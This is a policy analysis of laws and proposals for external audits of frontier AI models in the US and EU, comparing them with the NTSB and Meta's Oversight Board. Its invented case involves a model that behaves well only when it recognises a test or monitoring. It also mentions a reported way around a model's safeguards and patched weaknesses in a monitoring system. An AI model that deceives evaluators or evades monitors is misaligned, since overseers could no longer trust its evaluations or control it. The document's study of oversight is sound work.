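Illinois adopted SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit requirement starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must hire an outside auditor every year from that date, or from 90 days after it first qualifies.

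The developer chooses the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can make the auditor read them on site and forbid it to take notes. A developer that finds its auditor too strict can hire a different one the following year, and the Act doesn't require it to explain the change.

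The auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with a whole section of the Act, which requires it to publish a safety framework, follow that framework and issue a transparency report with each new model. The same section bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could examine whether "very low" was a misleading description of a model's risk. Many auditors will probably prefer to check whether the documents were published on time, which is easier and less likely to upset the client.

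The auditor's report must describe any material deviations, recommend improvements and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

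The two authorities can ask for access to the report but are entitled only to a version "with redactions". But the Illinois General Assembly exempted unredacted audit reports that the authorities hold from freedom-of-information requests, so it presumably expected them to obtain some, perhaps by subpoena.

An adverse report has no automatic effect, and the developer doesn't have to accept or even answer the auditor's recommendations. The developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, and up to $3 million for a later one, if it skips the audit, fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue. The state can therefore punish a developer that an auditor catches breaking its framework, but not one whose framework the auditor merely finds too weak. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes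 the new version with a justification within 30 days.

From January 2027, Illinois will require a large developer to have a current disclosure statement on file with the state in order to operate a frontier model. The statement lists the developer's addresses, main owners and contacts, and a developer without one can owe $1,000 a day. This is the only condition Illinois sets on operating a frontier model, so a developer does not have to satisfy an auditor before releasing one.

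### California and New York

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists the first as Chapter 179 of the 2026 statutes. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 establishes how third-party verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. California statutes normally take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them, so these two would normally do so in 2027, though particular duties can start later.

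Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, a developer would have had civil immunity for harms caused by a model if a private body designated by the Attorney General had certified it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). A later version replaced this arrangement with a state commission, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The commission would have written minimum standards based on existing law and more demanding standards based on emerging best practice.

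The announcement from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, describes the signed law as a framework for independent assessments. That sounds like a set of rules for reviewers rather than a licence that developers need before a launch. It is less clear how much weight a court would give a favourable assessment, and a developer would be unwise to assume that the signed law kept the immunity in the 2025 draft.

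As of April 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with California's Government Operations Agency and meet minimum standards in any AI audit conducted under a state statute (California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The registry would matter much more if California later followed Illinois in making audits compulsory. A state can remove a bad auditor from a register without affecting any developer's launch date.

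New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither law requires an independent audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes. A developer in New York must disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators to assess a model, but it does not have to use any. The legislature passed a stronger version in June 2025 that prohibited releases that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the prohibition. Even under the stronger version, the developer would have judged the risk first, and the Attorney General could have sued if he or she disagreed.

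Other states are experimenting with voluntary schemes. Virginia ordered a study of independent verification in April 2026, and Connecticut authorised a pilot in May, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Fathom has spent two years developing this model, so it has an interest in seeing the model spread.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers must evaluate these models and reduce their risks, but the Act itself doesn't require them to use an outside evaluator.

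The commitment to use an external reviewer comes from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers can sign the Code and rely on it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under that chapter, signatories have qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to testing it themselves. A signatory can skip the outside testing if the model is at least about as safe as a suitable existing model on the risk in question. It can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The signatory makes that judgement itself and promises to release the model only if it considers the risk acceptable.

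The developer gives the AI Office a longer report by the time of release, and attaches the evaluators' reports where confidentiality allows. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. The AI Office does not have to approve either version, and the developer does not have to wait for a reply.

So far the review is advisory. The Commission's own powers, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026, are much stronger. The AI Office can demand documents and information. After consulting a board of representatives from the member states, the Office can also evaluate the model, either because the information doesn't show whether the developer is complying or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and can request access to the model through a programming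 interface or other means, including its source code. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt an investigation by sending the AI Office a formal alert about a risk.

The experts supply evidence, and the Commission decides how to respond. If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce that risk. Where necessary, it can ask the developer to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose the same fines on a developer that breaks its duties under the Act or refuses access for an evaluation.

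The Commission doesn't have to adopt its experts' conclusions. It could decide that a restriction is unnecessary even if they consider a model too dangerous to sell, or restrict a model even if the developer's own evaluator is satisfied. A developer can challenge a decision in the EU's courts, but the decision stays in force in the meantime unless a judge suspends it.

The Commission does not appear to have announced a restriction or a fine under these powers by early December 2026. The powers were only four months old then, and the AI Office can ask a developer for documents without telling the public. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models that were on the EU market before August 2025 comply with the Act.

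### The FRONTIER Act

Even without a comparable statute, the US government has already stopped a release. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export-control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 worldwide. Sexton (2026) recounts in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who hadn't taken part in earlier evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. As Sexton argues, customers can learn little about safety from such decisions. A statute could at least require officials to give reasons.

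Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July. In September it was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The bill has separate requirements for reviewing compliance and adequacy. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years counts as "large" and would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own framework. This audit is similar to the Illinois one, and the auditor would not need a licence, as Policy Gradients explains. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have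 to hire an independent verification organisation to assess whether its precautions are good enough. These organisations are private reviewers licensed by the Commerce Department.

A developer's precautions are "good enough" here if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. Suppose a model has expected benefits worth $20 billion and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model would pass. Regulations might set a stricter standard. Otherwise the verifier would have to estimate a model's economic benefits as well as its dangers, and AI safety testers have little experience estimating economic benefits.

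At least every six months, the verifier would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to state whether those steps are adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would send the department the verifier's opinion and publish the report, possibly with redactions. If a federal or participating state attorney general thought a redaction was too broad, the department would review it within 30 days.

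The bill requires developers to respond to a verifier's recommendations, with a public official monitoring, but doesn't clearly require them to carry the recommendations out. It sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for developers that fail to hire a verifier, give it access or submit the required responses, but doesn't list failure to carry out a recommendation as a violation. It also tells the department to write rules on circumstances "mandating corrective action", which might give some recommendations legal force. However, the phrase appears in a passage about supervising verifiers and may concern only the verifiers' own shortcomings.

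A verifier has a stronger lever in an emergency. If it finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use:

- A provisional order can last up to 45 days. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger leaves no time.
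- The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request.
- A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding on current facts.
- A federal court in Washington can set aside a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful. It can't review a provisional order before then, except on constitutional grounds.

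Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years. Because the Secretary makes the decision, the bill avoids most of the constitutional problems with private vetoes. But the Secretary "may" act and doesn't have to, even after a referral. Sexton objects that neither this bill nor the draft it came from requires anyone to decide before a model's public release whether to block it.

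The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would discourage a repeat of the June directive, though officials might defend a similar order on other grounds.

### Other federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. The bill turns one part of the draft into legislation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Fathom reports that the draft had the verifier alert the US Attorney General and any state attorneys general who had opted in, and that these officials could then ask a court for an injunction. A judge's order is harder for a White House to misuse than a cabinet secretary's, but it may also take longer.

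In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proposal for federal rules, and Fathom describes the two as far apart. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block or deter a release if an outside assessment found unacceptable risk, which fits Amodei's call for regulators with blocking powers. OpenAI wanted the government to have only an advisory role and would have let developers hire their own auditors without a government licensing system. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models, would decide what counts as safe enough under Anthropic's proposal but set only the audit method under OpenAI's.

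Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, trusts private reviewers least. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that government examiners test the models, inspect the companies, and always decide themselves whether a developer's framework is adequate. Private verifiers could later help check compliance, with each developer at first undergoing one examination by the government and one by a verifier it chose. If the market for verifiers matured, the government would assign a second verifier in place of most of its own examinations, and a marked disagreement between the two verifiers would prompt further scrutiny. Developers would pay the fees into a fund run by the regulator, to make verifiers less dependent on their clients.

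ARI would let a senior official halt a model at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The request would keep the order in force while the courts considered the case, up to a fixed time limit. A court could uphold the order only if there were substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A developer would get before a judge much sooner than under the FRONTIER Act.

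| Proposal | Status | Who reviews | Who may stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, in committee in September 2026 | A licensed verifier that the developer hires | The Secretary of Commerce; a court can overturn a final order |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | A licensed verifier | A court, if an attorney general asks |
| Anthropic | Policy proposal, June 2026 | Qualified independent evaluators | The government |
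| OpenAI | Policy proposal, June 2026 | An auditor that the developer hires | Nobody |
| ARI | Policy proposal | The government, perhaps with private verifiers later | A senior official for 72 hours, then a court |

The proposals also differ in their treatment of state law. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, auditing or incident reports for catastrophic risk. This would probably displace the Illinois audit requirement, though the state could argue that an existing requirement isn't new. ARI's proposal would let states demand more than the federal minimum. If federal law leaves the Illinois Act in force, a developer could comply with it by meeting equivalent federal rules that the state has approved.

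### Legal protection after a favourable review

Illinois does not protect developers from lawsuits when they pass an audit, though such protection might make them more willing to accept one. Its Act leaves duties and remedies under other laws intact, so somebody injured by a model could still sue a developer that had passed every audit. The developer could, however, cite a favourable report as evidence that it made a disputed statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds, which is a defence under the Act.

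The EU doesn't offer immunity either. A developer can rely on the Code to show compliance, and the Commission must take the developer's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Neither rule makes an evaluator's approval a defence, and the evaluator might have looked at only one of several risks.

The FRONTIER Act's immunity clause protects the verifier. Nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed unless there was clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. The clause's purpose is sensible, since a catastrophe could cause billions of dollars in damage and few small organisations would take on the work if one missed flaw could bankrupt them.

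But immunity also removes a reason to be careful. ARI would accept limited protection while the government is examining the same risks, but not once the public depends mainly on private verifiers. The bill relies on licensing to keep verifiers honest. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified fell short of the standard, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and the model fell short because the developer didn't carry out that remedy. This gives verifiers a good reason to document weaknesses, but it could also encourage them to attach a long list of recommendations to every report.

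### The disputed rating under three laws

Suppose first that the launch in the invented case is in Illinois in 2028, and that the statutory auditor is the reviewer who finds the evidence for "very low" inadequate two weeks before it. The timing would be a coincidence, because the audit is annual and isn't tied to launches. The developer has 30 days to publish the report, so it can release the model after 14 days, before publishing. The Attorney General might read the redacted report two weeks after the release and consider whether the rating was misleading.

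The case could end there for several reasons. The auditor might have concluded that the developer had substantially complied, because its framework never specified how good the tests must be. The redactions might hide the flaw, or the Attorney General might have more urgent cases. If the state did sue, the developer could argue that it had reasonable grounds for the rating. If the developer lost, it would owe at most $1 million for a first violation, and the Act would not require it to withdraw the model.

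Suppose EU law applies, and the developer has signed the Code and hired the reviewer as its external evaluator. The developer submits the finding with its report to the AI Office, explains why it still considers the risk acceptable, and releases the model on schedule. If it uses the extra time allowed for the full report, the AI Office may not see the whole argument until three weeks after the launch. Officials can then demand more information, appoint experts to rerun the tests, and ask for a restriction if the results are alarming. The Commission could also fine the developer if it concluded that the original tests did not meet the Act's requirements.

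But the AI Office doesn't have to open an investigation, and the reviewer can't force it to. If the developer relies on the exception for models that are similarly safe to an existing one, it may never hire the reviewer. Even if the Commission has the reviewer's finding, it may decide that weak evidence of safety isn't a serious and substantiated concern about danger. The developer might also offer to build better tests. The Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter, which would leave the model on sale while the tests are built.

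The FRONTIER Act would bring the dispute to an official's attention sooner if the developer was large enough to need a licensed verifier. The Commerce Department would receive the finding on the same day as the developer, two weeks before the launch. The developer's written response would be due on launch day, and the verifier's opinion of that response a week later. Publication would not be due until the model had been on the market for 16 days.

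An emergency order could stop the launch, but the reviewer would have no basis for a referral because it found a flaw in the developer's tests, not an imminent catastrophic risk. The flaw also makes it hard for the reviewer to tell whether such a risk exists. The department could order a further assessment at any time, but the bill doesn't delay the release until the verifier finishes.

ARI's blueprint includes a rule that might have applied to this case. It would require a developer to halt further development or deployment until any dispute over the adequacy of a safeguard is resolved. If the rule also covered disputes about tests, the model would stay off the market during the dispute. ARI doesn't explain who could start a dispute or how long it could last, which would matter to a developer facing a stubborn examiner.

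## When a non-binding finding changes what a developer does

In the hypothetical case of the disputed rating, existing law would probably not stop the launch in time. The developer might still delay the model, or withdraw the words "very low", if it thought ignoring the reviewer would hurt it more than complying.

### A simple model

Suppose the developer cares only about money. Complying with the finding costs *c*. If it doesn't comply, there is a probability *p* that the finding becomes public, which would cost the developer *R* in lost business and goodwill. There is also a probability *q* that it has to pay a penalty of *F*. The developer complies when

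*c* < *pR* + *qF*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that delaying the launch to build better tests would cost $167 million, publication would cost $100 million, and the penalty would be $1.2 billion.

| Situation | *pR* | *qF* | Expected loss | Does the developer comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication likely (*p* = 0.8), some chance of a penalty (*q* = 0.1) | $80 million | $120 million | $200 million | Yes |
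| Publication unlikely (*p* = 0.2), same chance of a penalty | $20 million | $120 million | $140 million | No |
| Publication likely (*p* = 0.8), no penalty | $80 million | $0 | $80 million | No |

With these numbers, neither publicity nor the threat of a penalty is enough alone. If publication is likely, the developer complies as long as the chance of a penalty is above about 7%. Without a penalty, it wouldn't comply even if publication were certain, because $100 million is less than $167 million.

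The EU's AI Act allows a fine of $1.2 billion for a developer with worldwide turnover of $40 billion. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, so a 10% chance of one maximum penalty would add only $100,000 to the developer's expected loss.

The model treats publication and penalties as separate, but publication can make a penalty more likely because regulators read the news. If keeping the finding private also cut the chance of a penalty from 10% to 2%, the expected loss in the second row would fall from $140 million to $44 million. The model also includes only two choices for the developer. In practice, the developer could change "very low" to "low", which costs almost nothing and might satisfy most people who had heard about the review.

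A developer may act on a non-binding finding because the reviewer is right. If it learns that its tests can't detect deception, it may want to fix the problem before the model hurts somebody.

Companies also employ people who want to do the right thing. An engineer who has argued for months that a test is broken can take an outside review to a sceptical manager, and a chief executive may delay a launch simply because going ahead seems wrong. The formula includes neither of these influences, which could easily matter more than the fine. Personal motives can also work against acting on a finding, for instance if an executive has publicly promised a launch date.

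### Who can make publication costly

The size of *R* depends on who reads the finding and what they can withhold from the developer.

A large customer can postpone a purchase or ask for better terms. But most customers will never read a review, and those who do may find that the rival product has none. Customers could compare developers more easily if reviewers reported in the same format, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues recommend a standard structure for audit reports.

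Employees are probably better placed than customers to press a developer to act on a finding, because they understand it and are hard to replace. Anthropic employees who see the unredacted risk reports can check a reviewer's objection against those reports. But employees must feel safe raising a finding, which may be harder at OpenAI since it dismissed three safety specialists.

Investors have mixed motives, because an unresolved safety dispute might lower a company's share price, but so might a delayed product. They are likely to care most about safety when they expect lawsuits or a regulator's order.

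Insurers could charge more after an adverse finding, or refuse cover until the developer had dealt with it. Some have instead asked to exclude AI risks from their policies, and an insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to read reviews of it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject these requests quickly. They also suggest that governments require developers to have explicit cover for AI-related risks when buying AI from them. Insurance may not help much with the worst risks, which Anthropic thinks insurers may be unable to cover.

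Brundage and colleagues propose that governments make audits a condition of public contracts, with especially strong requirements in areas such as health and defence. A ministry could adopt this rule without a new law on AI releases, and a developer that wanted the contract would have to accept the audit. It is unclear whether a defence ministry would turn down the most capable model because of a critical review.

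There seems to be no public example of a customer, investor, insurer or government buyer turning down a frontier developer because of an outside review. Some may have done so privately, but for now the $100 million in the example is a guess about how they would react.

### Changes that followed a review

Developers have made changes after outside reviews, but the reviews did not necessarily cause them. A developer may already have planned the change, or something else may have prompted both the change and the review.

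OpenAI's monitoring system is probably the clearest case of a review causing a change. OpenAI might eventually have found some of the vulnerabilities itself, but the ones it says it patched closely match those METR and Redwood reported. That is good evidence that the review led to the patches, even though the reviewers had not verified the patches.

Anthropic's edits to its 2025 pilot report, and the corrections METR expected after its May 2026 review, are weaker examples because better descriptions of the evidence, though useful, don't by themselves make a model safer.

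Anthropic's announcement on 10 November that it had met its research threshold is much harder to interpret. METR had published its estimate of Anthropic's research speed five days earlier, which may have prompted the announcement. But Anthropic's own estimate had already been close to the threshold in August, and both organisations were looking at much of the same evidence. Anthropic was also writing for investors, and misleading them could have been expensive. METR's estimate may have changed the announcement's date or wording, or it may have had no effect.

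Outsiders can also change what a developer does without affecting its reputation. In June 2026, a company told US officials about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company couldn't require Anthropic to act, but the government's directive did. In the model, *qF* mattered here and *pR* may have been irrelevant.

Developers could make it easier to tell whether a review changed their decision by recording their plans before they open it. If the developer in the invented case had already written "launch on the 14th, rating very low" and then delayed, the review would be a likely explanation. Without such a record, outsiders have to rely on the developer's account, and a developer may want to look responsive or to deny that it gave way.

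### Recommendations after transport accidents

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has issued advisory findings since 1967. It investigates accidents, decides their probable cause, and recommends changes for regulators, manufacturers, transport operators and others to make. It can't order them to adopt its recommendations. Federal law also bars people suing for damages from using the Board's accident reports as evidence, so its influence comes mainly from publicity and persistence.

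Some recipients of NTSB recommendations must respond to them. The Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to answer each one in writing. The answer, which is public, must give a timetable for whatever the Secretary accepts and reasons for whatever the Secretary refuses. Private companies generally have no such duty, but the NTSB also seeks responses from them. In 2025 it analysed 132 responses and followed up 138 times by email or phone, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

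The NTSB reports that recipients have implemented 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed, a high rate for an agency that cannot compel anyone to act. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) shows the rate staying between 80.5% and 82.5% from 1988 to 2008. The rate may be a running total, in which case one bad year would hardly affect it.

The rate counts only closed recommendations, and NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* explains that closing one usually takes several years. At the end of 2025, the NTSB had 197 open recommendations to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard for which it considered the response unacceptable. Of these, 62 were addressed to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety. The NTSB closed five recommendations to that agency in 2025, all as acceptable, so the agency had a perfect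 record for the year among closed recommendations despite the 62 still open.

Across all recipients, the NTSB closed 113 recommendations in 2025 as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, an acceptance rate of about 90%. (Its website lists 67 and 9 for the same year, without explaining the difference.) The acceptable closures include cases where the recipient took a different action from the one recommended and the NTSB judged it good enough. Under the NTSB's 2008 *Status Definitions*, a recommendation counts as completed when the recipient's response indicates that the work is finished. The NTSB assesses these responses itself, which is better than letting recipients grade themselves, but it doesn't inspect every aircraft to confirm the work.

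Journalists who counted differently got less favorable results. Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* reports that nearly 25% of recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration since 2000 had either ended with unacceptable action or been replaced by a new recommendation after a later crash. Another analysis by a journalism centre, described in *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026), found that the Federal Railroad Administration had acted on only five of 81 recommendations.

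The recommended actions also differ greatly. After an anchor struck an oil pipeline off California, the NTSB recommended that the federal pipeline regulator publish a bulletin promoting better safety management. The regulator published it in March 2025, and the NTSB lists the recommendation as adopted. It would count as adopted even if no pipeline operator changed anything after reading the bulletin.

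A recommendation that costs little to follow can still be valuable. In 2022 a seaplane crash in Washington State killed all ten people on board, and the NTSB traced it to a missing lock ring in the plane's controls. The manufacturer has since told mechanics to fit a new ring whenever they repair or dismantle the part it secures. This inexpensive step may save lives. A combined rate is a problem because it gives the lock ring, the bulletin and the redesign of an airport's airspace the same weight.

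Responses to non-binding recommendations can differ even within one investigation, as they did after an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. That March, the NTSB made urgent recommendations about a helicopter route that passed too close to a runway, and the Secretary of Transportation acted immediately. In January 2026, the NTSB made 50 more recommendations. Six months later, its chair, Jennifer Homendy, told Congress and the public that "we are no closer today" to addressing many of the serious safety gaps, according to WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026).

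The NTSB records improvements made without a formal recommendation as "safety actions", and it counted 356 of them in 2025. Under its definition, a safety action may result from an investigation or be independent of one. Even an agency with nearly 60 years of practice, then, can't always separate the changes it caused from those it observed.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is a useful comparison because it issues both binding and advisory findings. Users can appeal to the Board when Meta removes a post or leaves one up, and Meta must follow the Board's decision on that post. The Board also recommends changes to Meta's general rules. Meta doesn't have to adopt these recommendations, but it has committed to answering each one publicly within 60 days, as Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* explains.

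The Board has more power over individual posts, which rarely affect Meta much, than over Meta's rules, which can affect billions of people when they change. A company would presumably accept binding review much more readily if it covered only such low-stakes decisions.

Some of the advisory recommendations have nevertheless had large effects. In 2025, on the Oversight Board's advice, Meta began letting users avoid a penalty for a first minor violation by completing a short educational exercise. According to the Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), nearly 3 million people started the exercise within three months, and most of them finished it. Meta also began labelling AI-generated content in May 2024 after the Board recommended it, though the approaching US election may also have influenced that decision.

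The Board wrote that Meta had implemented, was working on, or said it already followed 74% of the Board's 317 recommendations. The Board's August 2025 breakdown, whose categories add up to 315, is more informative.

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta implemented it fully | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows that Meta implemented it partly | 47 | 15% |
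| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta reports that it has done this, or already did, but has published no proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined | 46 | 15% |
| Meta omitted or reframed it | 26 | 8% |

Meta's preferred figure is higher still. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* states that the company has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. Exploring feasibility commits a company to very little. Depending on what counts, Meta's record on nearly the same set of recommendations ranges from 19% to 80%.

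The Board now often states in advance how it will decide whether Meta has implemented a recommendation, which makes it easier to notice when Meta uses a different test. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow what was spreading on its platforms, and replaced it with the Meta Content Library. The Board asked Meta to make sure the new tool was an adequate substitute, and said it would consider this done when a survey showed that at least 75% of a representative sample of users thought they could reasonably continue their research. Meta marked the recommendation "Complete" in an appendix on its progress in late 2025, citing user feedback and a public list of improvements but reporting no survey result.

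The same entry describes Meta's commitment as "Implementing in Part". The status "Complete" evidently means that Meta has finished what it was willing to do. A reader who saw only the status would reasonably think that Meta had done what the Board asked.

The Board has less influence when a recommendation conflicts with something Meta badly wants. Meta has been moving from professional fact-checkers to Community Notes, in which users add context to misleading posts. The Board had asked Meta to compare the two continuously and publish the results. At the end of 2025, Meta was still assessing whether this was feasible. In September 2026, Meta was testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries as a possible replacement for fact-checking. The Board warned that the notes were not a sufficient substitute and urged Meta to keep both, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks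 Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

Meta also pays for the Board, and has committed to fund it through 2028 (Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026)). Both organisations benefit from a high rate, since it makes Meta look responsive and the Board look influential. Neither is necessarily dishonest, and the Board deserves credit for publishing a table that undercuts its own headline. But a reviewer who wants to look influential has a reason to ask for things the company will accept.

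### A duty to respond for AI developers

External reviewers of AI developers make too few recommendations for the percentage accepted to be useful. Suppose the reviewer in the invented case made ten recommendations, nine about the wording of the risk report and one asking for tests that could detect deception. The developer could accept the nine, refuse the tenth, and truthfully announce that it had accepted 90%.

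Developers should have to respond to each important finding separately. The reviewer would decide which findings needed an answer, perhaps by grading them as METR already grades its objections. If developers had to reply formally to every minor comment, the important findings would be harder to notice.

The developer's deadline for answering a finding has to fit the speed of AI releases. A deadline of 60 or 90 days would be useless for a finding delivered two weeks before a launch. Ten days from the final text seems reasonable if the developer has already seen a draft and had the chance to correct factual errors. If the release is less than ten days away, the answer should be due before the release.

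A named executive should sign the developer's response to a finding, preferably the one who approved the original claim. This makes it harder for the company to issue a statement that no specific person believes, and it lets journalists, directors and judges know whom to ask. An executive who rejects the recommendation should give reasons that address the finding and identify the evidence for them, not just state disagreement.

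Someone other than the developer should keep the public register. It should list every finding that needs an answer, including those whose details are secret. Otherwise the developer could keep the worst findings off the register by calling them confidential. For an unpatched security flaw, the register could show only that a serious finding exists and when the answer is due, then add the details once the flaw is fixed.

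For the disputed rating, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | The tests can't distinguish a well-behaved model from one that behaves well only when it recognises a test |
| Importance | Undermines the "very low" rating |
| What would resolve it | Tests that catch nine in ten deliberately deceptive models, or withdrawal of the rating |
| Answer | Refused on day 10, four days before release, by the chief executive |
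| Reasons | Monitoring during internal use has found no deception |
| Reviewer's comment | Doesn't answer the finding, because a model might also recognise the monitoring |
| Check after six months | New tests built; they catch six in ten; finding still open |

Companies would most like to leave out the later check, and reviewers need a separate right of access to carry it out. The original reviewer or another one should apply the test written down at the start, so that the developer can't substitute an easier task. Brundage and colleagues argue that audit conclusions should lapse when their main assumptions no longer hold. A new model would often be reason enough to reopen an entry. Reviewers can be unreasonable, so a developer should be able to ask for a second opinion if a reviewer refuses to close a finding. Persistent complaints might go to the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and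 colleagues propose, a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

A statute, a contract or a developer's own policy could require the developer to answer a reviewer's recommendation. Under a statute, a public authority could fine a developer for answering late or not at all, but not for refusing the recommendation. The FRONTIER Act's 14-day response requirement is a start, but the answer goes to the Commerce Department, and the bill doesn't clearly require the developer to publish it.

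### Answers that are only formalities

The obvious objection, which is probably right, is that companies will hire somebody to write polite, empty answers. Meta answers every recommendation, and it assigned the "Complete" labels itself. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could also become a checkbox exercise.

The design above should discourage empty answers, because a company can't easily satisfy a numerical test with a paragraph about its values, and the reviewer's comment appears beside whatever the company writes. A bad answer can also be useful. If the chief executive's reasons don't address the finding, a customer learns that the developer may not have better ones, and an employee who knows the truth can see which statement to challenge.

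But the NTSB's experience suggests that public embarrassment doesn't always change what a recipient does. The NTSB publicly labels some responses to its recommendations unacceptable, and the highway safety regulator has 62 of these labels. Some of those recommendations may be too expensive or mistaken. A duty to respond is meant to let recipients refuse bad advice, but it also lets them refuse good advice.

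In the simple model, a public register raises *p*, the chance that a finding is published, to nearly 1. If there is no penalty and publication would cost the developer $100 million, a 20% chance of publication would lead it to make only changes that cost less than $20 million. With the register, it would make changes costing up to about $100 million. Those could include better tests, more monitoring and a more honest rating, but the developer in the example would still refuse a delay that cost $167 million.

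## Whether a reviewer should be able to stop a release

A reviewer with a veto could impose a delay that the developer would otherwise refuse. The developer could not release the model until it had dealt with the reviewer's finding, however much time or money that took.

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about vetoes. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) argues for a way to block or deter the deployment of dangerous models, while OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for the federal testing body, CAISI, to evaluate models but "not to approve or block deployments". Sexton thinks a model that fails its review should stay off the market. Most supporters of a veto would give it to a government and use private reviewers mainly to inform the decision.

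### The argument for a veto

The argument has four premises:

1. A developer gains from releasing its model.
2. Other people bear much of the risk.
3. Some of the harm can't be undone.
4. A developer can ignore advice, and has most reason to do so when following it would be expensive.

If these are all true, somebody other than the developer should probably be able to stop a release.

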